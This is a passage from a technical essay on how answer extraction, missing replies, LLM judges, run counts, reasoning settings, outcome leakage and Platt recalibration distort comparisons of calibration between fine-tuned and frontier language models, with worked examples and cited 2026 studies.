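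*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. Seven open models had to reply with a letter and a percentage, and the software could not read about 7% of the English replies and 9% of the African-language ones. Counting those replies as wrong answers given at each model's average confidence raised the calibration error by 0.051 in English and 0.029 in the African languages. Counting them at 100% confidence raised it by 0.056 and 0.039. As the formula predicts, the increase was larger in English despite fewer unreadable replies, because the calibration error started at 0.23 in English and 0.56 in the African languages.

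Much larger failures happen when the extractor doesn't suit the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports one in the study's own software, which accepted an answer only if the text, or its last line, began with the right letter. When five small models were prompted to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, their average measured accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A second extractor, which searched the same text for phrases such as "the correct answer is", put accuracy at 76%. A model with these accuracies that always stated 90% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.76 with the first extractor and 0.14 with the second.

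Token confidence has a similar problem, because the software must decide which letter's probability to use. The same researchers compared the raw probability of the chosen letter with its share of the probability on all valid letters. Over 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, switching between these measures changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. But they had used one rule to pick the letter and another to mark the answer, and with a single rule for both, the average change dropped to 0.114.

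### The same outputs, read by two extractors

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and code. Developers often report that this training also raises scores on general multiple-choice tests. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, asked how much of that gain comes from better answers and how much from a change in where the model writes them. (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu had already raised the problem in a 2025 essay on seven reinforcement-learning papers.)

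Lyu generated answers from released models and the base models they were trained from. Extractors copied from public code were run on these outputs first, followed by Lyu's own extractor, which accepted a stated answer either in a box or in ordinary text. The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from one family of releases, SimpleRL, on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge.

With the public extractors, the average gain from training was 22.5 percentage points. On the second reading, it was 4.0 points. By this measure, 82% of the reported gain (95% interval 77% to 87%) came from format. The base models mostly stated their answers in a sentence, and training moved many of those answers into the box, which the public extractors checked first.

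The results for one pair of models, Qwen2.5-7B and its trained successor, depend heavily on the answer extractor. All the figures below come from the same outputs on 500 ARC-Challenge questions.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two public extractors | Last answer box only | 30.6 |
| Lyu's extractor | Answer box or stated answer in the text | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's extractor | Answer box first, then letters in the text | 1.0 |
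| simple-evals' extractor | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even the 9.8 is probably too high. Lyu's extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the right answer in 43 of those 56.

The main result relies on an extractor that Lyu wrote, so it made sense to check it against independent readers. Two language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the right answers or which model had written each response, and a third settled their disagreements. By their readings, the format share was 77%. They credited the trained models with slightly more improvement because they found some right answers that Lyu's extractor had missed. The sample was too small to tell whether 77% and 82% really differ.

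The share of the gain that comes from format also varies with the prompt and the models. It was 79% when the prompt asked for a box and 86% when it didn't, but a pilot with a third prompt gave only 31% for one pair on MMLU. Three pairs built on Qwen models supplied nearly all of the gain in the main result. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, format accounted for an estimated 2% of the gain, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly every answer when asked. One pair isn't enough to tell whether size, training method or the base model explains the difference.

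Lyu's figures also describe new outputs from released models, so they don't measure how much of any published gain was due to format. In a survey of 18 recent releases, Lyu found 17 results on multiple-choice tests outside the training domain. Of these, 13 relied on answers extracted from generated text, so the same problem could have affected them.

Lyu measured accuracy, so any effect on calibration has to be inferred, though the inference is fairly direct. Suppose both models in a pair stated 95% confidence in every answer and the software counted unread answers as wrong. The calibration error would then be 0.95 minus the measured accuracy. The format part of the average gain, 18.5 points, would by itself lower the trained model's calibration error by 0.185. A frontier model could be at the same disadvantage if the extractor expects a format that only the fine-tuned model has learned.

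### Missing confidences, refusals and coverage

Forecasting tests have to extract a probability instead of an answer, which can be harder. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the software failed to find an answer in 0.25% of the first responses, but it failed to find a stated confidence from 0 to 100 in 27% of cases and a yes-or-no confidence in 13%. Reading the token probability of "True" failed in 0.01%.

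Such failures can be specific to one model and one prompt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, one prompt obtained a readable confidence from Mistral-7B in fewer than 5% of replies on three of five tests, while the rate with three other prompts ranged from 29% to 100%. An average over all the prompts would have hidden the near-total failures.

Researchers then have to decide what to do with the missing values. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and states 90% confidence each time. The software can read 80 of the replies, of which 72 are correct. It cannot read the other 20, which answer harder questions, but a person reading them would find 10 correct answers.

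| Treatment of the 20 unread replies | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.00 | 0.090 |
| Count them as wrong at 90% confidence | 0.18 | 0.234 |
| Replace them with random guesses at 25% confidence | 0.00 on average | 0.110 |
| Read them by hand | 0.08 | 0.154 |

Leaving out the questions with missing answers makes the model look perfectly calibrated, and counting them as wrong gives a calibration error more than twice the true one. The example is plausible. When a separate prompt asked only for a letter, Grimbly's models got 48% of the English questions whose answers had gone unread right, compared with 71% of the others. So the missing questions were harder than average, but the models still knew many of the answers.

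ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced unreadable replies and refusals with a random answer at 25% confidence. They argue that leaving them out would flatter models that refuse mostly hard questions. Most of the refusals were about the exact wording of books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. Models from OpenAI and the Gemini 2.5 family often declined these questions on copyright grounds, which has nothing to do with how uncertain they were.

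However, a random guess at 25% is perfectly calibrated, so this rule credits a model with good calibration on questions it didn't answer. The five models that did worse than random guessing on the whole test could have improved their scores by refusing every question.

The soft-Brier score that Turtel and colleagues use has the same weakness on hard questions. It assigns 0.25 to a missing forecast, which seems a fair penalty when the models score better than that. In the test by Afifi and colleagues, every model scored worse than 0.25, so a model that submitted nothing would have finished first. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 94% of the questions, while the other frontier models and the trained model answered 99% to 100%. Filling the gaps with 0.25 improved Gemini's score by about 0.002, the same as the trained model's lead over Claude Opus 4.5.

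Afifi and colleagues penalized missing forecasts more heavily during training. A missing forecast received a reward of 0.55, equivalent to a squared error of 0.45, which strongly encouraged the model to submit one. The rise in its coverage (the share of questions with a usable forecast) helps anyone who needs a forecast, but it makes the calibration result harder to interpret.

The untrained model's calibration error of 0.185 covers only the 79% of questions for which it submitted a forecast, while the trained model's 0.128 covers nearly all of them. Assuming that calibration errors on the answered and unanswered questions don't cancel when combined, the untrained model's error on the full set would have been about 0.146 if its missing forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and about 0.209 if they had an error of 0.30. Training would have reduced the error by only 0.018 in the first case, which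 is about the size of the random scatter in one such measurement, and by 0.081 in the second. Training probably did improve calibration, but we can't determine by how much from the published figures.

### Marking answers in free text

A person or program has to judge whether a free-form answer means the same as the reference answer, whereas a forecast can be checked against the recorded outcome and a multiple-choice answer against a key. Many studies of model confidence use a word-overlap score such as ROUGE-L for this and count an answer as right if the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

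Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is Paris". The reply contains the whole reference, so its recall is 1, but only one of its six words matches, so its precision is 1/6. The ROUGE-L score that combines the two is

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac16 \times 1}{\tfrac16 + 1} \approx 0.29$$

The rule marks this right answer wrong, while the one-word reply "Paris" scores 1.

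Token confidence for a whole answer is usually the product of its token probabilities, so it also depends on the answer's length. If each word is one token with a probability of 95%, the one-word reply has a confidence of 95% and the six-word reply about 74%. The longer reply gets both a lower confidence and a worse mark, so its confidence appears to have predicted an error even though the answer was correct.

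Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight measures of uncertainty with seven marking rules, using four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the measures changed with the marking rule. Answer length alone was competitive with proper measures of uncertainty under several rules based on word overlap or similarity of meaning, but it ranked last when language models judged the answers.

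They also had four people mark each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them most closely. ROUGE-L's usual score favored short answers, as in the Paris example. They prove that random marking errors only add noise and pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Errors correlated with the confidence measure change the ranking systematically, and a larger test doesn't remove this bias.

Santilli and colleagues measured AUROC, but the marking problem also affects calibration error. A small model fine-tuned on a dataset's answers learns to write just "Paris", while a frontier model may write a full sentence. If both state 95% confidence, a word-overlap rule can mark the frontier model's correct answer wrong, so that it counts as a confident mistake. Kim and Kang's geometric mean avoids the direct effect of length on token confidence, but it can't correct marking errors.

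### When the judge is a language model

Language-model judges make mistakes too. Let $\theta$ be the true accuracy, $q_1$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The measured accuracy is then on average

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. This judge overestimates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and underestimates it if the true figure is above 75%.

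If the judge's error rates don't depend on confidence, we can apply the same formula at each confidence level. For a perfectly calibrated model, the judge would mark 48% of the answers given at 30% confidence as right, but only 84% of those given at 90%. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, and both always state 90% confidence. The strong model's measured calibration error rises from 0 to 0.06, while the weak model's falls from 0.40 to 0.30. An imperfect judge can therefore shrink a real difference in calibration, in this case from 0.40 to 0.24.

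To correct the accuracy, Lee and colleagues solve the formula for $\theta$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If the judge in their example accepts 66% of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy is 60%. Estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ requires a sample of answers that people have also marked. With this judge and a measured accuracy of 30%, it would take about 200 such answers to narrow the 95% interval to 10 percentage points, even if the test were unlimited. Correcting each confidence bin separately would also require the judge's error rates to be the same in every bin, which someone would have to check.

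The judge's error rates may also differ between the models being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro. The denominator of Lee and colleagues' formula, $q_0+q_1-1$, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

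Using the same correction for both models can then add more error than it removes, because any mismatch in the error rates is divided by that small denominator. In the biology test, a shared correction gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. On mathematics, the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.64 and 0.67 for the two models, so sharing its correction was much safer. A comparison between a fine-tune and a frontier model needs hand-marked answers from both, especially if one writes short answers and the other writes long explanations.

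### Checking the stored outputs

Researchers can correct many of these errors afterwards if they keep the full text of every reply. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* recommends storing this text and publishing the exact rule that turns it into a score. Lyu's check runs a second extractor on the outputs, one that recognises both models' ways of stating an answer. This doesn't require running either model again. When the two extractors give different answers, a person can check a sample of those replies.

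Papers should also report coverage alongside each calibration error, separately for every model and prompt. For example, *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of valid outputs separately from the error of the valid ones, although it uses "calibration" to mean whether a model's random numbers follow a requested distribution. Models that had produced almost only valid numbers before fine-tuning still improved a lot, so better formatting could not explain the whole gain.

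The main comparison should score every question, using a rule for missing replies that the researchers chose before seeing the results. A second comparison can use only the questions that both models answered. This is a fairer test of the calibration of the forecasts the models did give, but it doesn't penalize a model for failing to answer hard questions. Afifi and colleagues have released the records of their individual runs, so anyone could recalculate the trained model's calibration error on only the questions that the untrained model answered.

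## How closed frontier models are set up as baselines

A frontier model's score also depends on how the researchers run it. They decide how many times to ask each question, how long the model may reason, what it can read, which version to call and whether to correct its probabilities afterwards. In most published comparisons, the researchers who made these choices had also built the fine-tuned model, so they had tuned that model but only configured the frontier model.

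### One run against seven

Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven runs of their own model for each question. They write only that o1 was "prompted with the same question text". They give no number of runs for o1, so they probably ran it once per question. They also don't say whether o1 was given the news headlines, though it probably was, since the dataset attaches headlines to every question.

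The number of runs matters because averaging improves the Brier score almost automatically. Suppose a model's forecasts for one question scatter around a mean $m$ with variance $v$. The expected squared error of a single run is $(m-y)^2+v$, and that of the mean of $k$ runs is $(m-y)^2+v/k$. The gain from averaging is therefore

$$v\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) measured this gain for GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new forecasting questions. A single run scored 0.152, and the mean forecast from ten runs scored 0.142. This gain of 0.010 implies that $v$ is about 0.011, so forecasts for the same question typically differed from their mean by about 10 percentage points. Averaging seven runs would have improved the score by about 0.0095.

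Turtel and colleagues' lead over o1 was 0.011. If o1 ran once and varied as much as GPT-5.1, combining seven runs would have removed most of that lead. However, o1 may have varied less, because GPT-5.1 could find different pages on each run. The lead in calibration is more robust, because their second fine-tune, which they do not describe as an ensemble, had a calibration error of 0.054, lower than the ensemble's 0.062.

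In Yuan and colleagues' own comparison, whether the result is significant depends on how many GPT-5.1 runs are in the baseline. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. For each question, the model was given GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on a group of about seven related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% or at least 5%. The revised forecasts scored 0.138, significantly better than a single GPT-5.1 run (p = 0.001). They were only 0.004 better than the average of ten runs, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.21). The revised forecasts also contradicted each other much less than the averaged ones did, which was the other aim of the work.

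### Reasoning effort

Most frontier models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and researchers don't agree on which level is a fair baseline. In Thinking Machines Lab's November post, Mantic compared its fine-tune with Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran two GPT-6 models at low effort. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, with up to 24,000 tokens per answer.

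Changing a model's reasoning effort can shift its score by as much as the leads that companies report. Lightning Rod Labs tested Foresight V4 at two effort levels. More reasoning improved its Brier score from 0.1737 to 0.1633 and its calibration error from 0.0764 to 0.0645. GPT-5.4, the best frontier model in the test, had a Brier score of 0.1783. Foresight V4 therefore led GPT-5.4 by 0.0046 at low effort, less than half the 0.0104 it gained from more reasoning. The company does not report the effort level it used for GPT-5.4 or the other frontier models.

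More reasoning doesn't always help, though. Igoe and colleagues found that reasoning improved the Brier score of an untrained open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 0.334 to 0.297. After training, the version that reasoned scored worse (0.207) than the version that answered immediately (0.193).

A higher effort setting might have made Fable 5.2 more accurate than Mantic's model, but it would also have widened the fifteenfold difference in cost. Running Fable 5.2 at every effort level and plotting accuracy against cost would show how much each changes.

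### What the models can see

Afifi and colleagues hid the market price from every model, but this hurt the frontier models' performance more than the small models'. They conclude that comparisons can "be reversed by choosing who sees the price". When a comparison depends this heavily on one piece of information, researchers should report results with and without it.

Giving every model the same tools can also favour the one that trained with them. Afifi and colleagues allowed three web searches per question and filtered out pages that might reveal the outcome. During training, their model learned to retry less often after an empty or filtered result, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. The frontier models had no training with this filter. Lightning Rod Labs instead gave every model the same prepared context, to test forecasting rather than search. This removes the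 problem of unfamiliar tools, but also any advantage a frontier model has in finding information.

A fine-tuned model may also have information about the base rate that a frontier model lacks. Igoe and colleagues asked models to judge biological hypotheses from earlier experimental results, and built the test so that half of the hypotheses were true. Their fine-tuned models could learn this rate from the training data. The frontier models, which lacked this information, generally gave probabilities that were too low. Telling them to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones.

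A careless set-up can also put the fine-tuned model at a disadvantage. The LessWrong post *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting* compared a fine-tuned model in a complex multi-agent system with a model that had not been fine-tuned in a simple system. The fine-tuned model did worse on 35 questions. The post acknowledges that the training, the system or the combination of the two could have been responsible.

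### Old baselines and known outcomes

The strongest baseline in Afifi and colleagues' October 2026 paper is Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous year, although Igoe and colleagues had already tested Opus 5 in July. A fine-tuned model that beats Opus 4.5 may not beat the best frontier models available when the paper came out.

Using old models in a backtest makes sense because a newer model may have learned the outcomes in training. Ni and colleagues checked this for GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol. They showed each model a Polymarket question, the event it belonged to and its end date, and asked whether it knew the result.

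| Model | Outcomes it claimed to know, 238 test markets | Correct among those | Outcomes it claimed to know, 440 later markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 81.9% | 97.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 68.1% | 98.8% | 0.0% |

A forecasting test would be worthless if a model already knew this many of the outcomes. If GPT-6-Sol gave 98.8% to each outcome it claimed to know and 50% to everything else, its Brier score on the test markets would be about 0.09. GPT-6-Luna would score about 0.06 if it gave 97.9% to the outcomes it claimed to know and 50% to the rest. The Polymarket price scored between 0.15 and 0.19 in the published comparisons.

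How much a model benefits from having outcomes in its training data depends on the task. Ni and colleagues predicted how prices would move over the next hour, and both GPT-6 models did slightly better on the later markets, whose outcomes weren't in their training data. Knowing who won an election doesn't help much in predicting how the price moved one afternoon during the campaign.

Lightning Rod Labs says it tested Opus 4.6 instead of a newer Claude model to avoid leakage, because the test questions resolved in the first quarter of 2026. That reason is sound, but it doesn't justify every older baseline. One question in Afifi and colleagues' evaluation, with a forecast date of 11 June, asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. Anthropic had published its system card for Opus 4.7 in April, so the answer could not have been in that model's training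 data. If most of the 265 test questions are as recent, Opus 4.7 could have replaced Opus 4.5 with little risk of leakage.

In November, Mantic used a stricter rule that allowed only questions dated after its own base model's knowledge cutoff, which rules out leakage into the fine-tune. The comparison is fair only if Fable 5.2's knowledge also ends before those dates, and any leak there would favour Fable. Few good questions open and resolve so soon after a cutoff (Mantic had 200), so a backtest that includes a current frontier model seldom has thousands of questions.

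### Recalibrating the frontier model

Before the test, the fine-tuned model has learned from the outcomes of hundreds or thousands of questions, while the frontier model has had no such feedback. A fair control is to run the frontier model on the same training questions, use the outcomes to fit a simple recalibration map to its probabilities, and apply that map to its test forecasts.

The usual map is Platt scaling, which has two parameters:

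$$\hat p = \sigma\big(a\,\operatorname{logit}(p)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An $a$ below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and an $a$ above 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. A positive $b$ raises every forecast, and a negative one lowers it. Temperature scaling is the one-parameter version, with $b=0$ and $a=1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature.

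Take the ten invented forecasts from the start, where the 90% forecasts came true 75% of the time and the 10% forecasts 25% of the time. With $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, the logit of 90% is 2.20, half of that is 1.10, and converting back gives 75%. In the same way 10% becomes 25%, while 50% stays put. The Brier score improves from 0.218 to 0.200. (In a real test, the map has to come from other questions.)

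Some models also need $b$. Suppose a model gives 20% to a group of hypotheses of which half are true. With $a=1$ and $b=1.39$, 20% becomes 50% and 50% becomes 80%. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it never moves a forecast across 50%. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports an extreme case on PopQA, where the stated confidence of the small open model Llama-3.2-3B had a calibration error of 0.568 before correction, 0.302 with temperature scaling and 0.008 with Platt scaling. These numbers would fit a model that was right about 20% of the time, because temperature scaling can lower an average confidence above 50% only to about 50%, which leaves an error of about 0.3.

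Fitting $a$ and $b$ takes little data. If the map has the right shape, errors in estimating them from $n$ questions add roughly $2\sigma^2/n$ to the Brier score, where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $p(1-p)$. With $\sigma^2$ at 0.2, this is 0.0016 for 250 questions and 0.0002 for the 2,113 questions that Afifi and colleagues trained on. Running Opus 4.5 on all 2,113 would have cost about $500 at their price of 24 cents per forecast. The frontier model must not have had access to the outcomes of the fitting questions. Otherwise, its confidence would be better justified on those questions than on new ones, and the fitted map would leave its new forecasts overconfident.

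### A study that ran the control

Igoe and colleagues fitted Platt maps to two frontier models and to their own fine-tunes, three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B called Ibis0. They trained Ibis0 on 96,000 hypotheses about drug effects on genes, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and genetic associations with human traits. One version writes a probability immediately, another reasons first, and the third is a classifier with a new output layer that produces the probability directly. The test had 2,000 hypotheses from each field. For each model and field, they fitted the map on half of the test hypotheses and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves.

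| Model | Brier score | After recalibration | Calibration error | After recalibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.066 | 0.021 | 0.82 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.031 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.260 | 0.024 | 0.74 |

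Before recalibration, both frontier models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and every version of Ibis0 did far better. Recalibration removed nearly all of the difference in calibration error, measured with a smoothed version that doesn't use bins. On the Brier score, Ibis0 with reasoning went from leading Opus 5 by 0.070 to trailing it by about 0.006, with overlapping intervals. The lead of the version that answers immediately fell from 0.084 to 0.008, and the classifier's fell from 0.100 to 0.029. The classifier's remaining lead comes from ranking the hypotheses better, which no increasing map can change.

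Igoe and colleagues object that recalibration is no substitute for training because it needs known outcomes. But training also needed them, 32,000 in each field, while each recalibration map used about 1,000. The objection does hold for a customer with no resolved cases, who can use Ibis0 immediately but would need someone else to supply the two numbers for Opus 5.

The forecasting comparisons didn't include this control, but their published figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. The table shows each model's Brier score minus its squared calibration error, which is roughly how much perfect recalibration would lower the score.

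| Comparison | Reported lead in Brier score | Estimated lead with both models recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues' ensemble over o1 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Foresight-32B over GPT-5 | 0.008 | −0.014 |
| Foresight V4, full reasoning, over GPT-5.4 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

GPT-5 would move ahead of Foresight-32B, but only by about one standard error on 251 questions. The other two fine-tunes would keep more than half of their leads. The estimate doesn't account for noise in the calibration errors, and it probably understates how much a very miscalibrated model would gain, because gaps are rarely the same size in every bin. For Opus 5 in Igoe and colleagues' test, the same method predicts an improvement of 0.057, but the actual improvement was 0.078.

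Afifi and colleagues' result is even more fragile. Setting $a=0$ turns Platt scaling into a constant forecast, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, so the best map cannot score worse than 0.25 on the questions it was fitted to. If the test questions resemble the training questions, a recalibrated Opus 4.5 would score about 0.25 or better, ahead of the trained model's 0.254. Recalibrating the trained model would also bring it below 0.25, and the published averages don't show which model would then be better.

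Recalibration doesn't always close the gap. *CHAIN* (2026) tests a forecasting method that organises evidence about causes before a language model makes its prediction and, as a control, applies six recalibration maps to the same models' direct forecasts. Temperature scaling was the best of the six, but its Brier score was still 0.036 worse than the new method's and its accuracy 8 percentage points lower. The maps were fitted on one set of questions and tested on another, which is a harder test than the one Igoe and colleagues used.

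### Whether a map carries over to new questions

Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this most directly in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. They had thirteen language models judge answers to eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, code and summaries, and state the probability that each answer was right. They then fitted maps on one task and applied them to another. The table covers the main experiment, which tested eight small open models on 56 ordered pairs of tasks, for a total of 448 transfers.

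| How they fitted the map | Average change in Brier score | Transfers that made the score worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 examples from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 examples from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

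The one-parameter map transferred much better, which seems to contradict the case for $b$. But $b$ probably absorbs the base rate of the task it was fitted on, which helps when the base rate stays the same and hurts when it changes. Each map was also fitted on only 24 examples, too few to estimate two parameters well.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, started with better probabilities than the other models, so recalibration could more easily make them worse. Platt maps from other tasks worsened its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while maps fitted on 16 examples of the new task improved it by the same amount and never made it worse. These effect sizes are imprecise because they come from one model and 24 test items per transfer.

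Even within forecasting, one calibration map may not suit every source of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a model that was overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from dbnomics, a source of economic data. To address this, it uses a Platt map with a separate offset for each source. It also warns that its historical results may be optimistic, because the fitting data could still include forecasts made for the same question on other dates.

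Borrowing a recalibration map from another system is riskier. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that Platt scaling, which pushed its averaged forecasts towards 0% and 100%, gave the best Brier score of several corrections. Yuan and colleagues applied that paper's fixed setting, $a=\sqrt3$ and $b=0$, to GPT-5.1. This setting turns a forecast of 70% into 81%, and it made the Brier score 1.7% worse. Averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle, so averaged forecasts may need this push when single runs don't. A researcher who tried only the borrowed map could wrongly conclude that recalibration doesn't help frontier models.

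A fine-tune's own calibration has the same weakness on new material. Igoe and colleagues trained the Ibis0 classifier on two of their fields and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in the calibration term of the Brier score, but essentially none of the improvement in resolution. Half of the hypotheses in each field were true, so the base rate it had learned still applied. On genetic associations, it scored 0.299 without training in that field, compared with 0.202 for Opus 5 without recalibration. A fair comparison on a new subject therefore uses a fine-tune and a recalibration map that were both fitted to the old subject.

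### What an API withholds and changes

The owner of an open model can read its token probabilities and can also replace its output layer. Igoe and colleagues replaced the output layer for their classifier, and that version ranked hypotheses better than either version that wrote its probability as text. Users of a closed model can't replace the output layer. Yuan and colleagues took their fine-tune's forecasts from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They considered this infeasible for GPT-5.1, so they had it write a number. GPT-5.1's forecasts improved on the originals by 5.8% and the fine-tune's improved on them by 9.3%, but the difference between the two models was not significant.

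Researchers also cannot always choose a closed model's sampling settings. Igoe and colleagues ran their own models at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which controls how much answers vary between runs, but Opus 5 does not allow that setting, so they had to use Anthropic's default.

A provider can also change a model without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, every hour for more than four months. It compared token probabilities from adjacent periods and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. All but three involved open-weight models, so open weights guarantee stability only to people who run the model themselves. The low count for closed models is weak evidence that they are stable, because the method can't monitor a model that doesn't return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient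 Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without token probabilities. It searches for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model visibly shifts its answers, then repeats them at intervals.

An unannounced change to a closed model can make a recalibration map inaccurate or a baseline impossible to reproduce. Researchers should fit the map and run the test close together in time, record the dates and save the model's responses. Igoe and colleagues report the date of their main frontier runs as 29 July 2026, and Afrin and Shihab released Sonnet 4.5's raw responses.

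### As shipped, or after equal effort

"Better calibrated than a frontier model" can mean that the fine-tune gives better probabilities when a customer uses both models as supplied, or that it still does so after someone has put equal effort into the frontier model. On Igoe and colleagues' test, Ibis0 with reasoning easily meets the first standard but fails the second.

Comparing the models as shipped is right for a customer who has no cases with known outcomes and doesn't want to tune anything. The comparison should use a current frontier model, one call per question and the settings that customer would choose. It is weak evidence about whether small models are inherently better at judging uncertainty, because adjusting the frontier model's probabilities with two fitted parameters may reverse the result.

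Giving both models equal effort can favour either one, depending on how effort is defined. If it means the number of runs, both models can benefit from averaging. If it means money, Afifi and colleagues' model could answer each question about 22 times for the price of one answer from Opus 4.5. If it means access to resolved questions, the frontier model gets at least a recalibration map fitted to them. A company that already has a few hundred resolved cases of its own can fit that map in minutes, and should do so before paying for a fine-tune whose main advantage is calibration.

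## Re-tests by others and the record of similar claims

In every published comparison of a fine-tuned model with a frontier model, the fine-tuned model's developers chose the questions, ran the models and wrote up the results. In a contest run by someone else, the organizer makes most of those choices. Two of the developers, Lightning Rod and Mantic, have entered such contests and done well.

| Contest | Entry | Result | Questions |
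|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena, sports only | Foresight-32B | First | 2,041 events |
| Prophet Arena, all subjects, March 2026 | Foresight V3 | First | Not stated |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Foresight V3 | Fourth | Not stated |
| FutureEval, spring 2026 | Mantic's system | Fourth of 173 bots | 293 |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Mantic's system | Ahead of all 600 or more human entrants | About 50 |

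These contests all use questions about events that have not happened yet, which removes the risk of leaked outcomes. But they rank entrants by overall accuracy, not calibration, and some test a whole system, including its search tools, rather than the model alone.

### Foresight on two outside leaderboards

Researchers at the University of Chicago run Prophet Arena and give every model the same context for each question, so a model can't win by searching better. This makes it the closest thing to an outside test of the fine-tuned weights. Lightning Rod reports that Foresight V3 took first place there, ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, all much larger models.

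The result deserves some weight because Lightning Rod did not write the questions and the frontier models were current or nearly so. But the company's announcement gives the ranking without scores or intervals, so a reader can't tell a clear lead from a tie. The company also made the announcement when the model had just reached the top. Positions on a live leaderboard change as questions resolve, and announcing the best one selects partly for luck, just as picking the best of ten checkpoints does.

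The sports result is for Foresight-32B, the model tested live on 251 Polymarket questions, and it uses a larger sample of 2,041 events. If those events are independent and paired differences have the standard deviation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the gap between two Brier scores has a standard error of 0.0044, about a third of that in the Polymarket test. A lead of 0.009 would then be significant, but Lightning Rod doesn't report how large the lead over Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was. Sport is also only one of the subjects that Prophet Arena covers.

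Both first places were for accuracy, not calibration. Lightning Rod says Foresight V3 ranked first by Brier score. Prophet Arena also measures calibration and betting returns, but the company does not cite its model's results on either. Its claims about calibration come from tests it ran itself. In one, a model trained on companies' annual filings predicted which of the disclosed risks would materialise. The company says this model matched GPT-5 in accuracy and was three times better calibrated. In another, on supply chains in 25 countries, it reports 59% better calibration than GPT-5.

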